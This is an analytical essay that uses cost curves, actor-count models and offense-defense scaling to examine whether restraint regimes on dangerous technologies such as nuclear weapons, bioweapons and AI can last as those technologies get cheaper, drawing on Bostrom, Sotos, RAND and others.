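# Falling costs of dangerous technology and whether bans can last

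## What the argument says

Governments, scientists and companies have long used treaties, laws, licences, professional norms and voluntary pledges to stop people from building or using certain dangerous capabilities. Any lasting arrangement of this kind is a restraint regime. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all have one, while cyberattack tools, armed drones and artificial intelligence have partial or proposed ones. Every such regime faces the problem that technology tends to get cheaper. A capability that only a superpower could afford may later come within reach of a small state, and later still of a company, a sect or a single person. As more parties become able to acquire it, a ban has to restrain more of them.

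This is the starting point of an argument that every restraint regime fails in the end. It runs:

1. The cost of a fixed harmful capability falls over time.
2. As the cost falls, more people, groups and states could acquire the capability.
3. In any large population, some small share would use it for mass harm.
4. Attempts therefore multiply, and a ban that can afford only a set number of failures has to stop an ever larger share of them.
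5. With costs falling long enough, only near-total control is sufficient, meaning prevention so thorough that almost no attempt, by anyone anywhere, succeeds. Without such control the ban collapses.

A fixed capability is a set level of performance or harm, such as an explosive of a given yield. Its cost curve is the record or forecast of what it costs each year. The best available capability may well become more expensive while last decade's best becomes cheap. The able actors are those who could acquire the fixed capability at its current cost if they chose to, though most never will. The breach rate is the expected number of successful violations of a ban per year.

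### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce.

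In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard can ask his colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he has to explain the danger, which spreads the secret. The US government can ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it cannot say why in public, and the physicists who lose their jobs will speculate about the reason. Some will guess right, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would not work either, because civilisation needs metal, and glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities turn to informant networks, police raids, continuous monitoring and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

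In the real world, by his count, nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima, and as far as anyone knew no non-state group had ever possessed one. He partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts, but adds, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

Bostrom draws a general claim from this, which he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, a set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

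The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, described by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motivations. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". A plainer name is the hostile residual, meaning the small share of able actors who would use a capability for mass harm even if they suffered greatly themselves.

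Bostrom describes several types of vulnerability, and Type-1 is the one that concerns falling costs. It covers technology so destructive and easy to use that, where policing and global governance are weak, the few people who want to cause mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. (His other types come from bad incentives and from accidents.) He rejects milder remedies as general solutions. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the idea, and deterrence fails because some people do not mind getting caught. That leaves policing backed by surveillance of nearly everyone. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

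In the thought experiment, a single discovery cuts the price of a bomb to almost nothing, whereas in the five steps the cost falls slowly, which leaves room to act. Bostrom allows that a dangerous technology might at first be hard to use and need special equipment, so that for several years only, say, specialists in one type of laboratory could use it. Screening those specialists more closely could then meaningfully cut the risk. The time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability is called the adaptation buffer, and people can use it to build defences. On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability also closes if someone finds a reasonably affordable way to prevent the damage.

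### How many would do it, and how many it takes

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the hostile residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He bases this on the diversity of human character, a list of motives (ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, curiosity about what would happen), and two groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda. He gives no survey or crime statistics to support the figure. He also points to malicious hackers, whose motives look similar, but concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to break into a computer.

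Making the residual smaller would help less than one might expect. If hostile people became half as common, he estimates that Type-1 risk would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reason is that nobody knows how many of them a given future technology would require. It might take hundreds, each destroying a city, or it might take one. If that uncertainty spreads evenly over several powers of ten, a factor of two covers little of the range. (The arithmetic gives 10 per cent for a spread of three powers of ten and 5 per cent for six.)

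Two variations on the thought experiment show the same dependence. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorist organisations would become a much larger threat, but the great majority of cities would probably escape destruction, and Bostrom doubts that this quite amounts to a civilisational vulnerability. "Moderately easy bio-doom" keeps the five people and the year but replaces the bomb with a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release. Here he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. The more harm a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause and still leave the world vulnerable.

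The cost is the same in both variations, so cost alone cannot settle whether a ban is adequate. Every state prohibits murder and murders continue, but hardly anyone concludes that the prohibition has failed, because society survives each one. A ban needs to prevent nearly every breach only if a handful of breaches would be ruinous. The fourth step above includes this condition in the words "can afford only a set number of failures", which are easy to miss.

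### Earlier and later versions

The mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar conclusion in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) while thinking about rival states. He argued that blocking one obnoxious technology would not work, because technologies and the sciences under them are so intertwined that in the long run only a halt to all technological progress would do. A more immediate problem is that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy, which in his experience kept classified work apart from open work for perhaps five years. Because harmful techniques have military uses, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who keep it, so enforcement would have to be worldwide. Von Neumann thought that an authority able to enforce a ban worldwide would be a sign that humanity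 had already solved its international problems, so it could hardly be the means of solving them. He could imagine people accepting such a prohibition only after the disasters had happened.

Von Neumann's argument is hardly about price, but it suggests why harmful capabilities might become cheaper without anyone intending it. If useful and harmful technologies share the same techniques, investment in the useful ones also pays for the harmful ones. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a report on whether faster science is worth its dangers, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that von Neumann may have been right but disputes that his argument is relevant today. Von Neumann required a lasting separation of the useful from the harmful, but Clancy answers that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close, since AI might provide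 defences.

Later writers, including the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, the astronomer Martin Rees in 2003, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, shifted the worry from states to individuals and small groups. According to Yudkowsky's wry "Moore's law of mad science", the intelligence needed to destroy the world drops a little every eighteen months. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls what these writers feared "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and easily executed recipes for immense destruction that are close to ungovernable.

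Nobody has stumbled on such a recipe yet, which Nielsen grants is some evidence that nature won't produce one by accident. It is only weak evidence that people who search on purpose won't find one. There are so many possible arrangements of matter that chance has tried only a minute fraction of them, even over billions of years, whereas someone with a deep understanding of the subject can go straight to the promising ones.

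### Four costs

"The cost" in the first step can mean at least four things: the price of one input, the cost of the whole capability, the cost of a successful attack, and the cost of carrying out that attack undetected. These can change independently, and people often cite evidence about one as if it were evidence about another.

Nielsen works out the cost of one input to a nuclear weapon, energy. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, which would cost something like $50,000 as electricity at about five cents per kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, so the price of energy is almost no guide to the cost of the capability. That cost also depends on whether a country already has a nuclear weapons industry. Nielsen cites a Brookings Institution estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for one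 B83 thermonuclear bomb, including research and testing, or about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. He finds that astonishingly low, but the estimate is for a country that already had the industry, which a newcomer would have to build first.

The main bottleneck also varies by field. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research; for nuclear terrorism, access to materials was a primary one. Much of the skill required is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from skilled colleagues, and which written instructions do not fully convey. Even if some laboratory input became much cheaper, the cost of the whole capability might therefore barely change. Clancy thinks that AI could lower the skill barrier substantially, though he is unsure how far anyone would get without tacit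 knowledge. That depends on uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI system than they would with other sources such as the internet.

An input control is a rule that makes a needed material, machine, service or amount of computing power harder to get. It is useful only if some needed input is scarce and hard to replace. The easy-nukes story assumes that no such input exists, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom says input controls work well against some threats but are useless against dangers whose ingredients are already widely available.

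Having a weapon is not enough for a successful attack, let alone a devastating series of them. Even if making one bomb were fairly easy, he writes, building hundreds and getting them into hundreds of cities without being caught would be a formidable task. Easy nukes therefore threaten civilisation only if there are hundreds of separate attackers. Secrecy also raises costs, because people in hiding cannot recruit, buy or test as freely as a government can. A ban may make it more expensive to stay hidden even if it does little to the price of inputs. Physics, materials, labour and the need for concealment can each set a cost floor, a lower limit that progress elsewhere cannot remove.

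### Fact and logic

Only the fourth step follows from logic alone. For any technology, if the number of attempts keeps growing while the number of successes a society can withstand stays fixed, the share of attempts it must stop approaches 100 per cent.

The inputs to that calculation are all matters of fact and may differ from one capability to the next. The cost of the whole capability may fall for decades or soon hit a floor. A lower cost may enable many more actors, or only a few if skill remains the bottleneck. Hostile actors may make up a larger or smaller share of the newly able than of the specialists before them. Once everyone alive could acquire a capability, a further fall in its cost adds no new actors, though each might try more often. Defences may or may not improve in the meantime, and near-total control may or may not be achievable.

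Nielsen notes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the ordinary sense, because it covers all possible future technologies, and even the self-destruction of a civilisation would not prove that the outcome was near-inevitable. Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on more than the laws of physics. A pathogen's danger depends on the immune systems it meets, and fire is less dangerous where there are fire brigades and building codes. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He places a continuum of positions between the two, and evidence can make either end more plausible without proving it.

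The claim that all restrictions eventually fail is easier to test because it is universal. A single capability would refute it if its cost always stayed high enough for restrictions to hold, or if a society could withstand occasional violations.

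## Models of how many actors a ban must hold back

The five-step argument gives the direction of change but not its size or speed. A ban might have to stop half of all attempts or 99.9 per cent of them, and it might take ten years or a thousand to reach that point. A simple model that treats money as the only barrier shows which quantities matter. In this model, an actor can acquire the capability once its budget covers the cost.

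### From cost to breaches

The model assumes that budgets follow a power law, in which every tenfold drop in budget multiplies the number of actors by the same factor. Large fortunes roughly follow this pattern, with far more people owning a hundred million dollars than a billion. If the exponent is a, the number of able actors in year t is

N(t) = N0 × (c0 / c(t))^a

Here N0 is the number of able actors at the start, c0 is the cost at the start, and c(t) is the cost in year t. Each halving of the cost multiplies the number of able actors by 2^a.

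Let q be the chance that an able actor attempts a violation in a given year, and s the share of attempts that the authorities stop. The able actors make N × q attempts a year, so the breach rate is

N × q × (1 − s)

If the ban can tolerate at most r breaches a year, it has to stop at least this share of attempts:

s ≥ 1 − r / (N × q)

When N × q is smaller than r, the right-hand side is negative, so the ban meets its target without enforcement.

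In this illustrative example, which describes no real weapon, the cost of a capability starts at $100 million and halves every two years for 20 years. The exponent a is 1.2. Ten actors can afford the capability at the start, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year. The target is one breach per 1,000 years.

At the start, ten able actors together make one attempt every 10,000 years on average, so the ban needs no enforcement to stay within a limit of one breach per 1,000 years. After 20 years, ten halvings have brought the cost down to about $98,000. Each halving multiplies the number of able actors by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so ten halvings multiply it by 2^12, or 4,096. The roughly 41,000 able actors now make an attempt about every two and a half years, and the ban must stop about 99.8 per cent of attempts to stay within the limit.

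The required share rises above zero after about five and a half years. It reaches 90 per cent after 11 years and 99 per cent after almost 17.

Nobody knows a or q with any precision. The table shows the share of attempts the ban must stop in year 20 for several values of each, with everything else as before.

| Exponent a | Able actors in year 20 | q = 1 in 10 million | q = 1 in 1 million | q = 1 in 100,000 |
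|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,560 | none | 61% | 96.1% |
| 1.2 | 40,960 | 76% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 327,680 | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The enforcement required in these results ranges from none to near-total control, although the cost falls equally fast in every case. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the hostile residual. That is a share of people, while q is a yearly rate, so his guess doesn't determine which column applies. If one able actor in a million were hostile and each hostile actor tried once a decade, q would be 1 in 10 million.

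Lowering q mostly delays the thresholds. With a at 1.2, a tenfold cut in q delays each threshold by about five and a half years. An input control that made the capability ten times more expensive would delay each by about six and a half. These delays are worth having, but if the cost keeps halving, the ban will eventually face the same requirement.

The requirement has an upper limit because the number of able actors cannot exceed the human population. If the example ran on past year 20, all eight billion people would be able actors after about 49 years, when the capability would cost around four dollars. The ban could then miss at most one attempt in 80 million. This is a crude estimate, because a power law describes the top of the wealth distribution much better than the bottom, but it shows how far the cost must fall before the number of able actors stops growing on its own.

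### Whether a ban can last for ever

A ban that meets a target of one breach per 1,000 years will still suffer a breach eventually. Suppose that breaches happen independently of one another, and add up the breach rate over all the years from the start to year T. Call the total Λ. The chance of reaching year T without a breach is then

e^(−Λ)

A ban's chance of lasting for ever is the limit of its chance of surviving to time T as T goes to infinity. This limit is positive if the breach rate summed over all time is finite, and zero if the sum grows without limit.

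A ban with any constant rate of breach will eventually fail, even if the capability never gets cheaper. At an average of one breach per 1,000 years, a ban has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a millennium, and almost no chance of lasting ten millennia.

It is not sufficient either. Suppose that the breach rate starts at one per 1,000 years and falls by 1 per cent a year. The expected number of breaches over all time is then only 0.1, and the ban has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. While costs are falling as in the example, the number of able actors grows by about 52 per cent a year, so the authorities would have to cut the share of attempts they miss by about 35 per cent a year to achieve this decline, which would be very demanding. If the cost reached a floor and the number of able actors levelled off, a cut of 1 per cent a year would be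 enough.

A ban can also fail because its breach rate falls too slowly. If the rate declines in inverse proportion to time, from one in 1,000 at the start to one in 2,000 after a thousand years and one in 3,000 after two thousand, the expected number of breaches still grows without limit, and the ban eventually fails.

This is awkward for both sides of the debate. Over an infinite horizon, a ban that stops a fixed 99.99 per cent of attempts fails too, as long as people keep trying, so near-total control isn't sufficient either unless it keeps improving. The claim that every ban fails in the end is then close to a truism about long periods, and falling cost mainly affects how soon it happens. (Where a society can absorb most breaches, only the ruinous ones belong in the sum.)

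The physician John Sotos applied the constant-rate version to civilisation as a whole in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He wanted to estimate how long civilisations capable of interstellar communication last, a quantity in the Drake equation for the number of such civilisations in the galaxy. In his model, E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that control some means of ending civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that each of them triggers it. A civilisation's median lifetime is then about 0.7/(E × P) years.

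Sotos puts E at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median lifetime of 1,000 years, P can then be no more than about 1 in 2,900. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise E, he counted author names on papers indexed under "genetic techniques" in PubMed, a database of medical research. There were over 1.5 million from 2008 to 2015, and almost 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. If E reached 10,000 and P were 1 in 10 million, the median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the risk would pass 1 per cent within a decade. If E reached a million, P would have to be under one in a billion to keep the risk below 1 per cent for a decade, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

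A publication count is a weak guide to E because Sotos counts only entities that can both make and deliver a civilisation-ending weapon. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than write papers about genetic techniques. He also has no data on P. His figures show what follows if E becomes large, but not whether it will.

Sotos also derives that if a constant E would give a median lifetime of M years, growth in E at a continuous rate g shortens it to ln(1 + gM)/g. At 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years drops to about 190. In the illustrative example, ten able actors and no enforcement would give a median of about 6,900 years before the first breach if nothing changed, but the median is 19 years when the number of able actors grows as the example assumes.

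If the authorities stopped 90 per cent of attempts throughout, and costs kept falling, the median would rise from 19 years to about 25. Stopping 99 per cent would raise it to about 30. Under exponential growth, each tenfold cut in the fixed share of attempts that get through adds the same five and a half years.

Variation in P around its average can shorten or lengthen survival, depending on its source. Sotos argues that it only shortens survival. That is right when entities differ from one another, and in the extreme case a single entity certain to act ends everything at once. But uncertainty about a rate that all entities share has the opposite effect. Suppose the breach rate is equally likely to be zero or one per 500 years. The average is one per 1,000 years, yet the chance of surviving a millennium is 57 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the rate were known to be the average. There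 is also an even chance of surviving for ever. So when it is unclear whether anybody would ever try, a best guess for q doesn't justify concluding that failure is certain.

### Whether a regime can carry the burden

The model so far leaves out the cost of enforcement. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), from the American research institute RAND, presents a framework centred on this cost for regimes that try to keep dangerous AI capabilities from untrustworthy actors. Each actor compares the private value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so as the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring. The regime tolerates access by some of them and has to keep out the rest. The gap between private demand and tolerated access therefore widens, and closing it takes more enforcement. The regime fails when this burden exceeds what it can sustain, so controls can weaken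 even if nobody changes the policy.

Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging from the mechanism, the conditions seem to be that the cost of acquiring a capability keeps falling relative to its value, demand outgrows tolerated access, and the burden of enforcement outgrows the regime's resources. Policymakers can do little about the long decline in cost, which comes from better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. They can reduce demand by making a capability harder to acquire, through export controls or rules on access to cloud computing, and they can choose forms of enforcement that stay cheap as the number of actors grows.

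That choice can greatly change the enforcement budget. In the illustrative example, the number of able actors increases 4,096-fold. If every additional actor costs as much to watch as the last, the budget must increase by the same factor. If the cost grows only with the square root of the number of actors, perhaps because the authorities watch a few suppliers instead of every customer, the budget increases 64-fold.

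Private value also limits demand, and unlike budget limits, this limit remains as costs fall. Someone who has no use for a capability won't acquire it at any price, so demand levels off once everyone who values it can afford it. A regime that can hold back that many actors will last however cheap the capability becomes.

Sytsma expects controls on acquisition to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time. He would use that time to build defences and to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread.

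Raising the price can also have side effects. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users choosing between channels that society can monitor and channels that it cannot. Policy changes the relative cost of the channels, which can steer users as intended, achieve little or speed up uncontrolled spread, depending on how they respond. In the basic model, a control that reduces N may also reduce s, because the users it pushes elsewhere are harder to monitor.

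### Which actors are dangerous

The basic model counts an actor as fully able once its budget covers the cost. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat ability as a matter of degree to ask whether many poorly resourced actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed among actors by a power law, so weak actors far outnumber powerful ones.

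They found that if an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, because an actor must pass every step in a chain and the chances of passing each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a step and ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. If all of them try once and the chain has five steps, the weak actors produce 0.1 successes on average and the strong ones about six. With two steps, the weak actors produce 100 and the strong ones about eight. The strong actors become the main source of risk once the chain has four or more steps.

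Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. A tool or commercial service that lets people skip steps could therefore matter more than one that makes every step slightly cheaper. They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint. In that case, the easy steps could become far cheaper with little effect on the breach rate.

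Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, takes this last point much further. He argues that one step on the way to a novel agent with global reach is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither new biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If so, only highly resourced actors who set out to do harm could succeed. He would rely less on controlling many people's access and more on intelligence work to find the few large programmes.

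Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who, he says, held that most of the danger comes from the many weak actors. In their abstract, that result holds only for short chains. Montague argues from theory because empirical data are lacking, so his estimate of the hardest step is a judgement. If it is right, the number of capable actors stays small while laboratory prices fall, and N in the basic model never starts to grow. If AI or some new method made that step easier, much of his conclusion would no longer hold.

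Nelson has since made a related complaint about AI companies. She and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They welcome the companies' attention to pandemics but object that it focuses on a lone terrorist with a virus, which leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

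If the actors differ this much, a single value of s is misleading. Cutting off key materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, according to RAND's (2026) strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. Well-funded groups and state programmes can work around such barriers, and higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught may be more likely to discourage them. The breach rate is then a sum over classes of actor, each with its own N, q and s. If the example also contained ten well-funded programmes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, and the authorities stopped half their attempts, these ten alone would cause a breach every 200 years on average. That is five times the target rate, even if every attempt by the other 41,000 actors failed.

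The same strategy combines nine safeguards, on the view that no single one can prevent an attack. Layering safeguards makes a high s easier to reach. Three independent barriers that each stop 87 per cent of attempts together stop 99.8 per cent, which is what the example requires in year 20. But the barriers are unlikely to be fully independent, since an actor skilled enough to pass one is probably better than average at passing the next. Three barriers may therefore stop few more attempts by the most capable actors than one would.

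### Ability and attempts

The basic model also needs a value for q, which counts of able people do not provide. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tries to estimate it from historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events. The paper considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them to plan an attack. On these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent, or from about once in 670 years to once a century, causing an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that past attackers are a guide to how many of the newly able people would try.

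Another approach starts from the rate of attacks instead of the number of people able to carry one out. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* combines the recent rate of about one biological attack a year with a power law for casualties, under which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extrapolating to attacks that kill more than five billion people gives a probability of 0.000014 per attack, or about one such attack in 70,000 years. This method avoids guessing q, but it assumes that the rate and size of attacks stay as they were, so the estimate no longer holds if falling costs change either. The paper calls this extrapolation naive.

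q also need not stay constant as the number of able actors grows. The first to afford a capability may be governments with military reasons to want it, and the next ten thousand may be companies with no such reason. If every tenfold increase in able actors brought in people a tenth as likely to try, attempts would grow much more slowly than the number of able actors. q could instead rise if later arrivals included more people with nothing to lose, or if a low price encouraged people to try on a whim. q also depends on s, because some actors give up when they expect to fail or get caught. The basic model leaves this out, and to that extent it overstates how much the authorities have to stop by force.

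### People who mean well

Hostility is not the only reason for breaking a ban. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some step alone. Each agent estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and p is the chance that one agent wrongly thinks it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

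1 − (1 − p)^N

This model has the same form as Sotos's, with errors of judgement in place of malice. In the paper's worked example, the true value of acting is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten.

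Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism, which they kept secret. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. They considered that this might help other countries build the bomb, but judged that the benefits outweighed the harm. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the magazine was wrong.

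The same arithmetic can stop a ban from starting. If a treaty takes effect only once every signatory ratifies it, a single government that misjudges the treaty's value can block it, and this becomes more likely as the number of signatories grows.

Well-meaning people can correct for the problem in a way that hostile ones would not. Someone who knows that others had the same opportunity and held back has reason to doubt their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case, the estimated value above which an agent should act rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If agents use these thresholds, q falls as N grows, but each agent must know roughly how many others there are and trust them to reason the same way. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it is a mistake to think the curse affects all agents, however well they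 reason.

Another critic doubts that unilateral action is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their remedy, a principle of conformity that would have people hold back from acting alone. The objection has some force, because the formula gives the chance of a harmful act only when the act really is harmful. If a ban is itself a mistake, breaking it may benefit everyone. But who is right makes little difference to how long bans last, because people who believe a ban is mistaken will break it either way, adding to the attempts by the hostile residual.

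### Actors who influence one another

All these formulas multiply probabilities as if each actor decided independently. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)*, which models how long different actors wait for an AI system when its developer declines to release it openly, lists what a similar assumption excludes from its model: shocks that affect several actors at once, competition for scarce inputs, coalitions, and learning from one another's success.

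These omissions bias the result in different directions. Coalitions pool budgets, so more groups can afford the technology than a count of single budgets suggests. Competition for a scarce input reduces the number that can. Learning is probably the most dangerous omission, because the first successful breach may reduce the cost for everyone who tries later.

Common shocks, such as a war or a leaked design, bunch attempts together. If one breach is expected on average over some period and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If they come only in bursts of ten, with the same average, the chance is under 10 per cent, but all ten happen at once. Whether bunching helps depends on how many breaches would be ruinous. It makes disaster less likely over a given period in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", where one release is enough, but more likely where disaster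 requires the destruction of many cities, since separate breaches might not reach that number in the period.

States also respond to what they fear others will do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation (2025)* models a race between technologies that help countries build nuclear weapons in secret and those that help detect them. In one version, AI tools reduce the need for tacit knowledge while detection lags, and two or three additional states start covert programmes partly because they fear that rivals will. With transformative AI, this reaction more than triples the cumulative risk of undetected proliferation over ten years, to 1.44 (a 76 per cent chance). With disruptive AI, a milder scenario, the cumulative risk rises from 0.26 to 0.36 (from a 23 to a 30 per cent chance), and with limited AI it doesn't change. These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes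 the additional states. They show that where only dozens of actors are able to build a weapon, as with nuclear weapons, two or three governments reacting to one another can matter more than growth in the number of able actors.

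## Models of attack and defence when both get cheaper

Technical progress rarely helps only one side. A program that finds software flaws helps both thieves who want to exploit them and companies that want to fix them, and when it gets cheaper, both can run it more often. Falling costs can therefore increase the number of people able to attack without increasing harm. The basic model omits this effect because it treats every attempt that the authorities fail to stop as a success. The size of the effect depends on how long a head start the defenders have and what they can do with it.

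### Head starts

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the head start for AI. Training an AI model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. In the longer first version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money an actor spends on computing power for training, f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into the performance p of the finished model. Both functions rise over time. Reaching a given p therefore takes less money each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and an actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a higher p each year (the performance effect).

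The basic model includes only the access effect. It omits the performance effect, which benefits everyone, including those already in the lead. Suppose a dangerous capability X appears once an AI model passes some level of performance. The companies that spend the most on training reach it first, followed by companies with moderate budgets, then individuals and academic groups. By the time the companies with moderate budgets have X, the leaders may have found a more dangerous capability, Y, but they have also had time to study X and prepare for its spread.

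Pilz and colleagues do not estimate the length of this delay, but a rough estimate is possible if budgets stay constant and everyone has the same chips and algorithms. If the cost of any fixed performance falls by a factor of F each year, an actor with 1/R of the leader's budget reaches that performance log R / log F years after the leader. For an actor with a hundredth of the budget, the delay is 6.6 years if costs halve every year and two years if they fall tenfold every year. Faster progress therefore shortens the leader's head start even when the gap in budgets stays the same.

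In practice, training budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers also keep more of their algorithms secret than they used to. Both trends lengthen their head start, but it ends at once if a developer publishes a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model) or if someone steals them.

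Developers may also never get a head start. They can fail to notice what their model can do until many people have it. And some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget, so the biggest spenders wouldn't necessarily reach them first. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-3.

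Even an early and lasting lead in spending loses value where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them, and smaller actors catch up. Leaders may still be able to defend themselves by running more copies of a model than an attacker can afford. Whether that is enough depends on how easy the capability is to defend against.

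### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the relative ease of attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. Better or cheaper technology counts as extra investment, so the question covers falling costs. They describe an attack by its contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any attacking effort A and defending effort D.

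One of their examples concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. Suppose that a system has N flaws and that each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker finds A flaws, up to a maximum of N, and the defender misses a share (N − D)/N of them. The expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

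With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this works out as follows.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly helps the attacker. Beyond five units each, the defender has found most of the flaws, and extra effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If the attacker puts in three times the defender's effort, the number of zero days peaks at 6.7 instead of 2.5, but it still falls to zero once the defender has found all ten flaws.

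The last row of the table shows a case where the five-step argument fails. Once the defender has repaired a flaw, no attacker can use it, so the number of capable actors no longer matters.

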